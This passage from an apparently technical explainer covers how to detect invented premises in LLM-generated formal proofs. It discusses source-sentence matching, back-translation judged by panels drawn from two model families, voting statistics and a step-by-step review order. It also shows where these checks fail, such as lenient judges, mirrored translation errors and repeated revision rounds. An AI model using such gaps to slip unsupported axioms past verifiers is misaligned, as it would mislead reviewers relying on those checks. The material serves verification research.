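Invented premises pose a further difficulty because FOL-Proof compares a formula with a sentence, and an invented axiom has no source sentence. The model must therefore name a source sentence for each axiom. If it names none for `R2`, a reviewer can see immediately that the axiom has no stated source. If it names "whoever is blue is nice", the solver finds that the axiom and the sentence aren't equivalent. This check would also reject the bridging rule for the Tokyo medals, since the passage never states it, so a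 reviewer who allows common knowledge has to approve such rules by hand.

### Translating the formal statement back into English

Research mathematics is too complicated for this kind of grammar. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead check formal statements in *TCSAlgBench* by translating them back into English. They collected 398 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers and had GPT-5.5 state each one in Lean. In a separate call, GPT-5.5 then described the Lean statement in English without seeing the original theorem.

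Two panels of models vote on the result. One panel compares the description with the original theorem, including its hypotheses and bounds, without seeing the Lean code. The other sees the theorem and the Lean code and looks for tricks such as an impossible hypothesis. Each panel has three GPT-5.5 jurors and three Claude Opus 4.8 jurors. To pass, a statement needs at least two votes from each model family on both panels. The system kept 221 of the 398 statements, or 55.5%. Yang and colleagues stress that this isn't an accuracy figure, because experts haven't validated the statements that passed.

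The method should still expose repeated inventions well, because the jurors compare the statement with its source instead of with other samples. A literal description of the cat file would include the sentence "everything nice is red", and a juror can see that the source has no such sentence. It matters that the second translator doesn't see the source, because a translator who knew what the theorem was supposed to assume might leave out the extra rule.

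The translator can still hide an error by making the same one in reverse. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a translator with the same habit might turn `Adores` back into "by". GPT-5.5 does both translations in *TCSAlgBench*, so this could happen there. A translator can also miss an error by relying on names. If a file defines "red" as "nice", a translator that reads the name but not the definition will describe an ordinary claim about colour.

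The comparison must also include the original text. Clark and Katz tested a version that leaves it out, in which a model translates a formula into English and back, and a solver checks whether the two formulas match. With Qwen, 78% of the altered ProofWriter formulas passed. If the model translates a wrong formula accurately in both directions, the formula comes back unchanged and passes.

A vote among judges mainly removes careless mistakes. If each judge overlooks an invented hypothesis 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three will miss it 10.4% of the time, and two such groups will both miss it only 1.1% of the time. But if 5% of invented hypotheses look reasonable to every judge, perhaps because they are common sense, both groups will miss about 6% overall, and adding judges cannot bring that below 5%.

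Majority voting can catch fewer errors than a single strict judge if most of the judges are lenient. In Clark and Katz's table, Qwen alone rejected 97.8% of the altered ProofWriter formulas, while a majority vote of three models rejected only 61.1%. Yang and colleagues require approval from both model families, which prevents one lenient family from outvoting the other.

Their system also gives each statement up to five rounds of revision. If one family rejects a statement by a single vote, three new jurors vote once and the better result counts. This saves good statements from unlucky votes but also gives bad ones more chances to pass. A fault with a 10% chance of passing in each round has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five rounds, unless a revision removes it.

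### A working order for a reviewer

No study seems to have tested these methods together on invented premises. The following order puts the cheap and certain checks first, so that people read as few premises as possible:

1. Run the exact checks. Compile the file, audit its axioms, compare the theorem with a locked statement if there is one, and compare the stages if the model worked in two. Then delete the premises that the proof doesn't need.
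2. Draw further samples, keep those whose proofs failed, and compute a support score for each remaining premise.
3. Compare every remaining premise with the source text, including those with full support. Remove the premise, have a solver find a situation that this admits, and ask which sentence rules it out. For simple English, a grammar can check the translation. For advanced mathematics, use a back-translation and judges from more than one model family.
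4. Have a person read the premises that the proof uses next to the source text, starting with those that failed a comparison.

The third step takes more work than checking only low-scoring premises and will produce more false alarms, but it is the only one of the first three steps aimed at invented premises that recur across samples.

Two answers to the cat problem show the difference. In the first, the model proves that the cat is red from `R2`, which appears in one of five further samples. In the second, it proves that the cat isn't red from a new rule, `N1`, which appears in all of them:

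```lean
axiom R2 : ∀ x : obj, Nice x → Red x      -- in one of five further samples
axiom N1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → ¬ Red x    -- in every sample
```

It is easy to see why a model might repeat `N1`. The rule is common sense, and it is also a given premise in one of the worked examples in Kim and colleagues' prompts. The two rules do equally well on most of the checks:

| Check | `R2` | `N1` |
|---|---|---|
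| Does the file compile? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the proof need the rule? | Yes | Yes |
| Support score | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Can the model also prove the opposite answer? | No | No |
| Situation that removing the rule admits | A blue, nice cat that isn't red | A blue, nice cat that is also red |
| Sentence that rules this situation out | None | None |

Sampling flags only `R2`. Asking a second model might not help with `N1`, because that model probably also assumes that blue things aren't red. Comparing the rules with the text exposes both, provided the judge has to name a sentence.

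The reviewer will probably treat the two rules differently. `R2` has no basis in the text or in common knowledge, so the reviewer deletes it and the answer becomes "uncertain". `N1` is a reasonable belief about colours, so whether it can stay depends on the task. If the task allows only what the text states, the reviewer deletes `N1` too, and the answer is again "uncertain". If the task allows common knowledge, the reviewer can keep the rule but should state it with the result: "the cat isn't red, assuming that nothing is both blue and red".
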